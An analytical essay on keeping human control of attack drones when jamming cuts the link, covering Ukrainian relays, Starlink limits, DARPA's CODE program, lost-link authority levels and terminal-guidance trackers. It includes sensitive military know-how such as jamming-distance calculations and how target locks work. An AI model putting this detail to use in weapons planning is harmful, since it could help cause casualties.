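A relay is a second aircraft that receives the operator's signal and retransmits it from closer to the attacking drone. Suppose that in the same example a relay as powerful as the operator's transmitter hovers 3 km from the target. The attacking drone now loses contact 0.7 km from the target instead of 2.4 km, so it flies without contact for about 26 seconds instead of 86. The relay still receives the operator's signal, because the jamming there is about 54 times as strong as the signal and the link tolerates jamming up to 100 times as strong. A relay flying high enough can also keep a line of sight over hills.

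Farrell (2026) reports in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* that Ukraine's 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment pairs two types of attack drone with reconnaissance drones that both find targets and relay the radio signal. The link works only while the relay drone stays in the air. Kostiuk and colleagues say that the relay drones used with ground robots are easy to detect. When Reuters reporters visited the 422nd, one of these attack drones missed a fuel truck, and a Russian missile hit the reconnaissance drone following the truck (Arab News' *Russia tries to jam Musk’s Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones*).

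In a mesh network, many drones relay messages, so losing one need not break the connection. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal report, says the equipment is expensive and the video often lags badly. Drones can also use mobile phone networks, but the same report says these cover only some areas and are easier for Russia to jam than satellite links.

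### Satellite links

For distances that cable and ordinary radio cannot cover, Ukraine has relied mainly on Starlink and its military version, Starshield. The drone's antenna points at the sky, so hills rarely block the signal, and the antenna is less sensitive to jammers on the ground. The pilot can be anywhere with a connection, even "a café in Kyiv", according to a drone maker quoted in Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. A terminal costs about $300, according to UA.News, less than a long fiber spool.

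Ukraine used these links in 2026 for a large campaign of what it calls middle strikes, between about 35 and 300 km behind the front. Farrell describes the Hornet, an American-built drone that costs about $5,000 and carries a Starlink terminal, attacking fuel and supply trucks in large numbers. Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, puts the reach of strikes flown over Starshield at 125 miles, or about 200 km. Trucks move, so nobody could have fixed their positions before launch, but a pilot with a video link could still find them.

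Russia has responded with jammers built to disrupt Starlink. An adviser to Ukraine's defense ministry told Reuters in July 2026 that the Volna Kupol Garant system could destabilize Starlink over about 20 square kilometers, and that Ukraine had detected about ten of them. If the affected area is a circle around the target, its radius is about 2.5 km, which a drone flying at 100 km/h crosses in a minute and a half. Ten systems would cover about 200 square kilometers, a small part of the occupied territory, but Russia places them near towns and military sites, where the targets are. The analyst Rob Lee warned that more of them could make the campaign harder.

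The worst interruption came from the provider. On the night of October 14, 2026, Starshield connections began to drop without warning on drones flying faster than some limit between 72 and 161 km/h (Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026)). Drones worth millions of dollars drifted until they crashed, according to Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*. Service returned on October 24, but Ukrainian units reported a limit of about 160 km/h again in November (The Straits Times' *Zelensky says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine’s defences*), and soldiers told Cook mid-month that it was still in force. Militarnyi says the White House asked for the October restrictions, while the Wall Street Journal says Elon Musk ordered them. SpaceX denied making any change in November (Fakti.bg's *Ukraine*).

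Pilots could still attack below the limit, but slower drones are easier to shoot down, and one pilot told the Journal that hitting a target often took more of them. Rival satellite services have smaller networks, cost more or need specialists on hand. These problems are a good reason to carry a second kind of link and to program drones to do something better than drift when they lose contact. They are a weaker reason to let drones choose targets, because the obstacle was a decision in the United States that could be reversed, as the October decision was.

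### Attacking the jammer

A jammer has to transmit, so the enemy can locate it. The 422nd Regiment helped destroy two of the systems that disrupt Starlink, one of them within hours of being detected. A crew commander told Reuters that the regiment's Starlink drones flew without problems after the strike. According to RBC-Ukraine, Russian units also use fiber-optic drones to hit jammers so that ordinary radio drones can fly.

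Destroying the jammer first lets the person on the link keep full control afterwards, but it delays the main attack. It works better against large, scarce jammers than against small ones. When each vehicle carries its own jammer, destroying the jammer is hardly easier than destroying the vehicle.

### Choosing the target before the link drops

Planners can also accept that the link will fail and have a human decide earlier. For a fixed target, such as the bridge in the earlier example, the decision can come before takeoff. Refineries and arms factories inside Russia are fixed targets too. Starlink and Starshield don't work there, and the Wall Street Journal says Ukraine steers its strikes on them by other methods.

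When the target is a vehicle, the planners can pick a point on the route where the link should still work, perhaps at the top of a climb, and require the pilot to identify the target there. If the pilot cannot, the drone turns back. Once the pilot has identified the vehicle, onboard tracking has to keep the drone on it through the jamming.

The drawback is that nobody can stop the attack after the link fails. This matters more the longer the drone flies without a link. Little is likely to change around a tank in eleven seconds, but a bridge that was empty at takeoff may be full of refugees two hours later.

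### The alternatives compared

| Option | Range | Cost | Human control kept | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber-optic cable | Usually 15–25 km, about 50 km at most in routine reports | Nearly $1,000 for 30 km of cable in late 2026 | All of it, until impact | Broken cable, wind, weight, shortages |
| Hopping or spread-spectrum radio | Similar to ordinary radio | Low, with commercial parts | Commands often survive where video fails | A strong jammer near the receiver, terrain |
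| Directional antennas | Similar to or longer than ordinary radio | Higher if the drone must carry and steer one | More of the flight under control | A jammer in the same direction as the operator, terrain |
| Relay or mesh network | Tens of kilometers, more with several relays | At least one more aircraft | Full control, sometimes with delay | Loss of the relay, jamming near the target |
| Satellite link | Hundreds of kilometers, within coverage | About $300 for a terminal, plus service | Full control outside jammed areas | Specialized jammers, the provider's decisions |
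| Attacking the jammer | As far as other weapons reach | A separate strike, and delay | Full control afterward | Many small jammers |
| Choosing the target early | Any distance for fixed targets | Little beyond planning and guidance | The choice of target, without the power to stop | A target that moves or a scene that changes |

### Missions for which the premise holds

Within about 25 km of the operator, a human can usually be kept on the link by flying the drone on a cable, as both armies do in large numbers. Advocates of autonomy can fairly reply that a cable slows the drone and restricts its turns, which rules it out for chasing fast aircraft. They can also say that fiber is scarce and expensive, but that is an argument about cost. Supporting it requires a comparison of prices, and anyone who makes it accepts that a person could have stayed in control.

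Against fixed targets, the premise fails at any distance as an argument for machine target selection.

Keeping a human on the link is hardest when the targets are moving and far behind the front. Links suited to short-range drones don't work for an aircraft hundreds of kilometers away, and a relay may not survive there. But Ukraine's pilots have used satellite links to hunt trucks at ranges of up to 200 km. A person who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said the pilots have also searched for ballistic-missile launchers inside Russia using HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service that works there. The person said HiSKY needs specialists present during missions, so it suits a few valuable targets better than daily attacks.

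Another objection is that any transmission reveals the sender's position. This is a problem for an aircraft deep inside enemy air defenses, because its signals could help the enemy find it. The aircraft can stay silent and still receive an order to stop, but the commander would have to learn from another source that something was wrong. The objection doesn't apply to the cable, and a pilot who flies by satellite can sit far from the front.

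The premise therefore holds best for a weapon that must find moving targets beyond the reach of a cable, with no relay likely to survive and no usable satellite link over the search area. A war against an enemy able to attack satellites might produce many such missions. The war in Ukraine provides little evidence of how many, because Russia has jammed Starlink around particular sites but has not shut it down across the theater.

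## What DARPA's CODE program set out to do and what it showed

DARPA started its CODE program in 2014 for missions against moving targets far behind the front, where it is hardest to maintain a link to a human operator. Over five years, contractors developed software for what DARPA calls collaborative autonomy, in which a group of uncrewed vehicles share data and divide tasks under one human commander. In the final tests, drones in the Arizona desert continued their missions without GPS or contact with their commander. DARPA's public accounts of these tests contain almost no measurements and leave unclear whether the drones could attack a target that no person had approved.

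### The problem DARPA wanted to solve

When CODE began, most military drones needed a pilot and a sensor operator in constant control, plus a large number of analysts, all working through the data link. According to DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015), this made drones expensive to use in large numbers and poorly suited to chasing mobile targets at long range where an enemy contests the radio spectrum.

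DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), a notice to industry from the same month, lists four weaknesses of the existing fleet. Missiles were inflexible and drones depended on their operators, so neither could react well to changes. Using traditional methods to make them harder to shoot down would be expensive or impossible. Systems near the enemy worked in isolation and relied on distant assets for navigation, targeting and communication. Finally, large crews cost money and slowed operations.

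Jamming accounts for only part of this list, so CODE's results have to be sorted by which problem they address.

The notice also counts cruise missiles and decoys as unmanned aircraft. In Corbett's example, a drone that lost its link flew back to report what it had found. A cruise missile can't land and fly again, so if it finds a target but doesn't attack, the force has wasted an expensive weapon. That makes it more tempting to let the missile attack.

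### How the vehicles work as a team

A lone drone needs its own sensors, navigation and long-range radio, but drones in a team can share these. In DARPA's notice, an aircraft with a long-range sensor locates a target and guides a less capable aircraft toward it. Others relay messages or help another that has lost track of its position. Two aircraft may identify an object more reliably together than either could alone if they view it from different angles or with different kinds of sensor.

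All this requires communication, but not much if each aircraft processes its own sensor data. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), which drew on CODE's technical documents, puts a recognizable picture of a military vehicle at 10 to 20 kilobytes, small enough for the program's 50-kilobit-per-second link. A text report with a position, a label and a confidence score might need only 100 bytes, so the same link could carry about 60 of them each second, but a commander who receives only the label "missile launcher" has no way to check it.

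Messages between neighboring aircraft are also harder to jam than messages from a distant commander. Bradford Tousley, who directed the DARPA office responsible for CODE, told Scharre that jamming a link over 1,000 miles is very different from jamming two missiles that fly 300 meters apart. The jamming-to-signal formula shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a jammer 10 km from the team transmits with 100 times the power of each friendly radio, and a link fails once the jamming is 100 times as strong as the signal. When a commander 100 km away transmits, the jamming at the team's receivers is 10,000 times as strong as the signal, so the message is lost. When a teammate 300 meters away transmits, the signal is about 11 times as strong as the jamming. The jammer would have to come within 300 meters of the receiver to break that link.

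A team that spreads out to search loses much of this advantage. If its members were 10 km apart in the same example, their links would be at the point of failure.

DARPA also wanted an open software architecture, with published interfaces that would let other companies add modules and let the services install CODE on aircraft they already owned. The contractors built on standards that the Army, Navy and Air Force were already adopting.

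### How the team re-plans after a loss

DARPA has described re-planning in outline but not the algorithms behind it. Combining its accounts gives roughly this sequence:

1. The commander gives the team a goal and an area, and sets rules about which actions need approval.
2. The software divides the work, for example by giving each of six aircraft one strip of the search area.
3. One aircraft stops responding.
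4. The remaining aircraft exchange data and reassign its strip. They may also recruit a CODE-equipped aircraft from a nearby friendly unit.
5. The software works out how the new plan affects the rest of the mission and displays it to the commander.
6. Depending on the rules, the team either carries out the plan immediately or waits for approval.

Engineers often handle the fourth step as an auction. Each aircraft calculates a bid for the extra task, such as the time it would need to get there, and the lowest bidder takes the task. If one aircraft could reach the abandoned strip in four minutes and another in nine, the first would go.

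When the link to the commander fails, the fifth and sixth steps no longer work, because nobody can see or approve the new plan. Before CODE, a drone that lost its link reverted to its last programmed mission, according to DARPA (2019). A CODE team keeps the commander's goal and continues to adapt its plan. The rules from the first step then have to cover everything the commander would otherwise decide, including whether the team may attack.

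When a teammate goes silent, the remaining aircraft also can't easily distinguish a crash from jamming. If jamming splits a team of six into two groups of three, each group may treat the other as lost and take over all its tasks. This wastes fuel in a search. In an attack, both groups might send a weapon at the same target, or one might continue an attack that the other has been ordered to stop.

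### One commander for the whole team

DARPA wanted one person to command six or more vehicles, so contractors built an interface for giving orders to groups. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) describes a commander who circles several aircraft on a screen, names them Group 1, circles part of the map and tells the group to search it. The software divides the search among the group's aircraft and reassigns their previous tasks to the other aircraft.

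Scharre describes a DARPA video from May 2016 that depicts an attack. The commander orders a group of aircraft to search a marked area for antiaircraft artillery and destroy it. As the aircraft find suspected targets, the commander confirms what each one is, but this does not authorize an attack. The software then proposes a strike on a surface-to-air missile system that it has identified with 90 percent confidence. It displays a photograph and a diagram of the expected damage, with a hospital just outside the affected area. The commander looks at them and approves the strike by clicking "Yes".

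The software has done nearly all the work here, but a person has selected the target. If the 90 percent figure is accurate, one in ten such identifications is wrong, so the commander's check of the photograph matters. That check requires a link that can carry the photograph to the commander and the answer back. The low-bandwidth link in CODE's specifications would be enough, but the video doesn't show what happens if even that link fails.

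### From simulation to flight tests

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014) reported a plan for three phases, with $14.3 million, $15 million and $25 million for contractors. The program apparently cost more, since DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists $66.9 million for fiscal years 2017 to 2019 alone, although some of that may have gone to government laboratories.

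Phase 1 took place in simulation and lasted until early 2016. Jean-Charles Ledé, the program manager, said the phase demonstrated the potential value of collaborative autonomy and that the two lead teams selected about 20 autonomous behaviors to develop. DARPA did not list the behaviors or give simulation scores in its announcement.

For Phase 2, DARPA awarded contracts in 2016 to Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, which worked with six smaller companies from the first phase. They flew RQ-23 Tigershark drones at the Navy's China Lake range in California, with CODE software controlling direction, altitude, speed and sensors. According to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), these flights validated the software architecture and the framework for testing it. Ledé said the flights exceeded their objectives but described the collaborative abilities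 as still to come. Phase 2 therefore showed that the software could fly a drone, but not that a team of drones could hunt for targets together.

Raytheon alone continued into Phase 3. The most ambitious tests that DARPA has described took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2018 and lasted three weeks. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that up to six real aircraft and up to 24 simulated ones flew together as stand-ins for strike aircraft or missiles. A human commander gave them objectives, and they searched for and engaged targets behind simulated air defenses, in scenarios that denied them communications and GPS for extended periods. Some targets were in the original plan and others appeared during the mission.

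The final demonstration followed at Yuma in February 2019, with six Tigersharks and up to 14 simulated aircraft. In four runs, the test team activated simulated targets, threats and countermeasures to see how well the drones could achieve their objectives. DARPA reported success even without communications or GPS.

DARPA closed its part of the program that year and handed the software to Naval Air Systems Command, which develops and buys the Navy's aircraft. The Navy had already built a repository of the algorithms and a laboratory where other services could adapt them. DARPA had not set out to build a finished weapon, and CODE ended as a government-owned software library.

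### How DARPA's wording changed

In 2015, DARPA wrote that CODE's vehicles would recommend actions to a supervisor, who would approve or reject them or tell the vehicles to collect more data. By June 2016, "pre-set mission rules" determined whether the software waited for approval. In November 2018, DARPA reported that vehicles with degraded or denied communications had pursued their objectives "without live human direction".

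The 2015 announcement already left room for this apparent gradual retreat from human approval. In the same paragraph, DARPA promised a supervisor's approval and described the aircraft finding targets and engaging them "as appropriate under established rules of engagement". Such rules can require approval for each target or allow attacks on a whole category of targets. DARPA never withdrew the earlier wording, and its program page, now marked complete, still describes a supervisor who approves or disapproves the team's actions.

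The simplest explanation is that the 2015 wording describes a team with a working link and the 2018 wording describes a team without one. A supervisor can't approve anything without a link, so the promise of approval never applied to the denied environments the program was named for.

### Whether the team could attack an unapproved target

Scharre, whose book came out before the Yuma tests, found mixed evidence on whether a person would approve each attack. In the interface video, a person does. In another DARPA video, two teams of aircraft fly toward a missile site that a person has already chosen. A new high-priority target appears on the way, and one team diverts to attack it while the other flies on. Scharre infers that the commander supervises this attack but doesn't have to approve it. For the new target, that would make the aircraft an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

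DARPA's instructions to developers don't resolve this. They call for giving the commander enough information to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each engagement.

When Scharre asked about this, Tousley, who headed the office that ran CODE, answered, "that final decision is with humans, period". But he meant command of the mission, which might not include approving every target. That would depend on the rules of engagement, he said, and those might be looser in an intense war against an equal opponent. He saw it as a question for commanders and policymakers, while DARPA's job was to find out what was technically possible. He also doubted that jamming would be everywhere all the time, and he still wanted a low-data-rate link to keep a person involved.

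The account of the 2018 tests is the strongest evidence that the team could attack without approval. DARPA reports that the aircraft engaged "both pre-planned and pop-up targets" in scenarios without communications. Pop-up targets appear after the mission has begun, so nobody could have selected them individually before launch. If the link stayed down from when such a target appeared until the simulated attack, no person selected it.

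DARPA doesn't state that the link stayed down throughout. The same release mentions "minimal communication", so an aircraft might have sent a picture over a low-bandwidth link and received approval. The commander might also have given permission in advance to attack any air defense system in the area. Under the directive's definitions, advance permission of that kind would still leave target selection to the machine.

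The software could therefore probably carry out a simulated attack on a target that no person had approved. There is no public evidence that the Department of Defense ever authorized it to do so with a live weapon. Directive 3000.09 would not allow a weapon classed as semi-autonomous to select a new target after losing its link, so the department would have had to treat a weapon that did so as an autonomous weapon system. DARPA could settle what happened at Yuma by publishing the mission rules for each run and a record of the link's status at each simulated attack.

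### What the tests left unproved

The Yuma tests are good evidence that several drones can keep coordinating after they lose GPS and contact with their commander. This supports the claim in the argument from jamming that the vehicles can carry on alone. The tests are much weaker evidence of how well a team would do so in a war.

DARPA has published no success rate, count of wrong targets or comparison with drones that followed their last instructions. The final demonstration also had only four runs, and a system that failed half the time would still have about a 1 in 16 chance of completing all four without a failure. The 2018 series may have included many more runs, but DARPA doesn't give the number.

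The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for. The test team scaled the simulated threats to match, a sensible and inexpensive way to check the planning logic. But an aircraft ten times as fast reaches a target in a tenth of the time, so unless its sensors can detect targets ten times as far away, the software has less time to identify the target and revise the plan.

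The targets in the final demonstration were simulated too. Software can react correctly to a simulated missile launcher and still fail to find a real one under camouflage netting, or confuse it with a fuel truck. Scharre writes that automatic target recognition had historically been too unreliable for autonomous attacks, and that it was unclear whether several viewpoints would improve it enough. DARPA's accounts of Yuma don't show whether they would. This gap matters most for attacks made without human approval, because no person would catch the error.

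It is also unclear how the testers denied communications. They may have used real jammers or switched off the link to the commander. If they left the links between the aircraft alone, the tests showed what a team can do while those links work, but not whether the links would survive an enemy's jamming. The Phase 3 plan called for an "active, unpredictable adversary", but DARPA doesn't say whether an independent team played that role at Yuma.

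Tousley acknowledged to Scharre that a swarm able to carry out a mission might also carry it out against the wrong target. He also worried that autonomy was advancing faster than the ability to test it.

### Later use of the software

Public accounts of CODE after 2019 describe test flights, mostly by General Atomics Aeronautical Systems (GA-ASI), which makes the Predator drone. On October 28, 2020, CODE software flew the company's jet-powered Avenger for more than two hours without a pilot steering it, according to GA-ASI (2020). An operator set the objectives from a small commercial computer, and the Avenger and five simulated aircraft then searched for other aircraft. The War Zone's *General Atomics Avenger Drone Flew An Autonomous Air-To-Air Mission Using An AI* connects the flight to Skyborg, an Air Force program to develop software for drones that accompany crewed fighters.

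GA-ASI later combined CODE with newer methods. ASDNews' *GA-ASI Flies Completely Autonomous UAS Flight Using Avenger* (2022) reports a flight in which CODE helped connect an infrared sensor to an AI program that rerouted the aircraft as it detected threats. The company also used CODE on the Avenger in a test with four aircraft carrying the same type of sensor.

These flights show that the software could move to a faster aircraft and a different mission, as DARPA had hoped. They add little to the argument that weapons need more autonomy because of jamming. The 2020 flight used a working radio network to carry the operator's instructions, and in its account of the flight the company doesn't mention any attempt to cut the link.

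CODE is harder to trace after that. In November 2023, an Avenger flew a mission with real and simulated aircraft, using a government-supplied "autonomy core" and software from a Navy team, as GA-ASI (2024) reports. Scientific Systems Company, one of the original CODE contractors, supplied the software that commanded several aircraft through a simulated air defense mission while a person supervised on a tablet. The company doesn't name CODE in its account, so the autonomy core may have grown out of CODE or been developed separately.

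## Deciding what the weapon may do when the link drops

A vehicle's lost-link behavior is whatever its programming makes it do once the link has gone, even if nobody planned it. When Starshield connections failed in October 2026, some Ukrainian drones drifted until they crashed. Most lost-link behavior concerns flying. Lost-link authority is a narrower term for the decisions about force that a weapon may still carry out without its link. People have to set this authority before the link fails because they can't change it afterwards.

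### A scale of authorities

The options below run from the least authority to the most.

| Lost-link authority | What a person decides beforehand | What the machine decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return or abort | Where the drone flies, lands or crashes | How to get there | Drones that fly home under the ArduPilot autopilot |
| Loiter and try to reconnect | Where to wait, and for how long | How to stay there until the link returns | The American MQ-9 Reaper |
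| Continue to a fixed place | The place to hit, and usually the route | Navigation and the final dive | Ukrainian strike drones with terrain matching |
| Finish an attack on a marked target | The individual target | How to track it and steer into it | Ukrainian FPV drones with terminal guidance |
| Attack a described type of target | The type, the area and the time | Which object to attack, and when | The Israeli Harpy |
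| Choose and reassign targets within a team | The goal, the area and the rules | Which targets to attack, and which aircraft attacks each one | CODE, apparently, in simulated attacks in 2018 |

The largest step is from a marked target to a described type, because from there on the machine selects the target.

Returning home is the safest option for bystanders. On small drones that run ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, the user can select this option. The military objection is that jamming then becomes a complete defense, because it makes every drone turn around. A one-way attack drone may also be unable to land safely with its warhead, so aborting means crashing, and someone has to choose a place where the crash will do no harm.

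A Reaper that loses its link flies a preloaded route and can circle while its crew tries to reconnect. That suits a large aircraft that has many hours of fuel and isn't under fire. A small battery-powered drone can't wait long, and it won't reconnect if it circles inside the jamming.

Some Ukrainian pilots fly their drones through jamming. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an interview-based study that mostly describes 2024, explains how this works with VGI-9, a widely used targeting system for FPV drones. The pilot's screen shows the signal strength and the noise level. When jamming begins, the pilot switches on a cruise mode that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction but gives it no authority to attack. If the drone gets through the jamming, the pilot takes over again and looks for a target.

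Drones that fly on to a fixed place when the link drops are also common. The medium-range drones that Axe describes switch to terrain matching when they lose contact with the operator. According to CSIS, Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 km wide along the border, and their planned routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. Ukraine has still tried to keep a person involved at the end of the flight. The Lyutyi, reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, flew parts of its route alone, but an operator handled most of the final approach. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how the operator stayed in contact.

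Operation Spiderweb, the 2025 attack on Russian air bases, shows how authority to finish a planned attack can blend into the wider authority to attack a described type of target. Ukraine said that drones which lost their signal continued along planned routes and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets, according to *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН's summary of a Business Insider report. People had chosen the air bases, and if they had also assigned each drone a particular parked aircraft, the drones were finishing planned attacks. If the software picked whichever bomber it detected, it was using the wider authority.

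There is little evidence that fielded weapons have the authority to choose and reassign targets within a team. Ukraine had run only small experiments with swarms when CSIS did its research. In 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues still judged small teams of people and machines more viable than autonomous swarms, because of limits in communication and reliability.

### How terminal guidance finishes an attack

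Terminal guidance is the most common answer in Ukraine to losing the link near a target. With VGI-9, an attack goes like this:

1. Before the mission, the operator enters a PIN that unlocks the targeting function. An enemy who captures the drone can't use it without the code.
2. The pilot flies to the area by live video. An enlarged picture in the corner of the screen helps with identifying targets.
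3. The pilot finds a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock.
4. The software follows the selected point and steers the drone down toward it.
5. While the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example toward the thinner armor on a tank. If the link has failed, the drone continues without them.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrated a similar module to CSIS. The pilot framed a moving truck in a magnified part of the picture and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck from frame to frame while another flew the drone. A neural network kept correcting the truck's outline as it moved.

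A tracker of this kind doesn't need to identify the object it is following. The simplest version stores the part of the image that the pilot marked and looks for the closest match in each new frame, many times a second. This makes it cheap, but it will follow a bush as readily as a tank if the pilot marks the wrong spot. Only the pilot judges whether the object is a lawful target.

A Ukrainian drone's video feed, which Russian forces reportedly intercepted, shows how quickly the handover happens. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* relays Defense Express's analysis of the footage. The drone loses its control signal several times early in the video. At 56 seconds, the screen shows that the system is waiting for someone to confirm a target. Six seconds later it has locked on, and the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking".

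According to the same article, the main limitation is that a pilot still has to fly the drone to a point where it can lock on, so the attack may fail if the link drops before then.

### Systems, prices and range

By August 2026, many Ukrainian drones had some form of target lock, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyzes combat experience for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which relays his interview with Business Insider, lists the Hornet, the LITAVR drone and The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module among the systems that offer it. Kohanets's *New AI-Guided Drone System Helps Ukraine Bypass Russian Jamming* reported in December 2025 that the FPV maker Vyriy had put TFL-1 into mass production on its Vyriy-10. The Lviv company DoD Solution supplies guidance that can follow a moving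 vehicle.

Ukraine's use of drones with AI features is growing fast. In 2024, it began buying 10,000 of them, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

The Fourth Law told CSIS that its terminal guidance module cost around $50 to $100, including a camera and a small computer. The cable for a 30 km fiber-optic drone cost nearly $1,000 in late 2026, so terminal guidance can cost a tenth as much or less. The module also weighs less, and there is no cable to snag. But if the drone has no link, the pilot can't turn it away in the last second, as a pilot with a cable can, so it will finish the attack even if another vehicle drives into view.

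The Hornet is a much larger system. It flies 150 to 190 km at 100 to 120 km/h with a warhead of up to 5 kg, according to УНІАН's *РФ навчилася протидіяти дронам Hornet, що влаштували "логістичний локдаун"*. Its pilot steers it over Starlink, but a steep dive or sharp turn can point its antenna away from the satellites. The target lock then covers a loss of link caused by the drone's own maneuver, not by jamming. The same article quotes a Ukrainian officer as saying that Russian troops have partly learned to counter the Hornet.

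For small drones, lock-on distance matters more than flight range. CSIS reports that target recognition range had improved from 300 meters to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. ZIR, another Ukrainian kit, locks on at 1 km and can guide a drone for up to 3 km. Its reported precision is about 90 cm against targets moving at up to 64 km/h. These figures come from interviews with manufacturers and users, and CSIS doesn't describe any independent measurements.

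A lock at 1 km is enough against some jammers but not others. CSIS says Russian portable jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 meters, so the pilot can mark the target well before the drone enters that radius. In the earlier worked example, a jammer as powerful as the operator's transmitter broke the link 0.9 km from the target, which would leave the pilot about four seconds to lock on after coming within range. A jammer ten times as powerful broke the link at 2.4 km, before the pilot could have locked on even in the best conditions.

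That gap can be closed without having the drone select its own targets. In the same example, adding a relay aircraft moved the point where the link fails from 2.4 km to 0.7 km, which is inside a 1 km locking range. The relay and terminal guidance together let a person choose the target and the drone reach it, though neither would be enough alone.

### What the hit rate rests on

The best-known figure for these systems comes from CSIS, which says autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. CSIS mainly uses the term for guidance over the last stretch of the flight, after the pilot has identified a target.

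The estimate is based on interviews. CSIS writes that several people from different Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed the figures were correct. It cites no trial, dataset or number of flights, and drone makers have an interest in a high figure.

CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, but the ranges it gives imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times.

The comparison also depends heavily on who is flying. CSIS's interviewees put the success rate for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones at 10 to 15 percent, and at 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots. Jajcay's team hit its target on 43 percent of its sorties without terminal guidance. A success rate of 75 percent would be about 1.7 times as high. If every drone the team lost to enemy jamming had hit its target instead, the rate would have been 74 percent. For a team like his to reach 70 to 80 percent,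 terminal guidance would have to rescue nearly all the jammed flights or correct many of the pilots' own mistakes as well.

It is also unclear which flights CSIS's figure counts. Suppose 100 drones take off and 30 lose their links before their pilots can mark a target. If 75 percent of the remaining 70 hit their targets, that makes about 53 hits. A manufacturer could report a 75 percent hit rate after lock-on, but a commander planning an attack needs the rate for all drones launched, which is about 53 percent.

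A "hit" can also mean different things. Operators told CSIS that the systems strike within a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone will probably hit a tank but may miss the weak point that would destroy it. CSIS also reports that one or two drones per target now achieve what used to take eight or nine. The two success rates imply roughly the same numbers, so this may be the same estimate in another form and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

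Terminal guidance very probably helps, because it addresses a common cause of failure and both armies keep buying it, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. A trial that randomly assigned the same pilots drones with and without the module, and counted every takeoff, would provide better evidence.

### How an approval ages

A pilot who marks a truck approves an attack based on how the truck looks at that moment. The approval becomes less reliable over time, at a rate that can be calculated with simple geometry.

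If a vehicle moves at a steady speed in an unknown direction, it must be somewhere inside a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time since anyone saw it:

Area = π × (speed × time)²

| Time since last sighting | Farthest the vehicle can go at 40 km/h | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 56 m | 0.01 km² |
| 86 seconds | 0.96 km | 3 km² |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² |
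| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,000 km² |

The 86 seconds are the time without a link in the earlier jamming example. Ten minutes is about seven times as long, but the area is almost 50 times as large because it grows with the square of the time.

Whether the weapon hits the right target depends on how many other things in that area look like it. Suppose there is one similar truck for every 5 km². The circle then contains on average 0.6 other trucks after 86 seconds and 28 after ten minutes. Software searching for the truck the pilot marked could attack any of those 28 instead, and some of them may be carrying food.

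The formula gives an outer limit on where the vehicle can be. Real vehicles mostly stay on roads, which makes the area smaller, but other trucks use those roads too. Knowing the vehicle's direction also narrows the area for a while.

A drone that keeps the truck in view the whole time avoids this problem. Its tracker recorded the truck's position a fraction of a second ago, so the circle has no time to grow. The circle starts to grow when trees or smoke hide the truck. If the truck reappears after five seconds, the software has to search about one hectare and will probably find the same truck. If it reappears after ten minutes, the software is looking for any vehicle that fits the description, and the pilot's original mark does little to ensure that the drone attacks the right one.

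The authority a drone needs when it loses its link depends on whether it is near the target or earlier in a long mission. Near the target, the drone can keep the marked vehicle in view for the short time that remains, so letting it finish the attack only modestly extends the pilot's decision. A drone that loses contact an hour before reaching the search area has no marked target to follow. Its designers can program it to go to a fixed place, try to reconnect, or search for a type of target. Only the last option requires the drone to select what it attacks.

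The location of a fixed target such as a refinery stays valid for the whole flight, but the number of people there may change. One Lyutyi operator told CSIS about a target more than 1,250 km away. At 150 km/h, a drone would need over eight hours to reach it, and by then the night shift may have gone home and the day shift arrived. For such a target, planners should ask how many people could be there at any time during the possible arrival window, not only when the attack is approved.

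### How far weapons had moved beyond marked targets by late 2026

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes theirs as the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from a Russian drone with autonomous AI targeting.

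Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation of the case. Ukrainian experts found cameras on the drone but no antennas for a link to an operator. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted. Drones from these attacks contained small Nvidia computers holding pictures of the terrain, and code that reportedly showed what kinds of targets the drones had been trained to attack. The experts think an operator sent the drone toward the gas station and that it then picked its final target there, most likely propane tanks.

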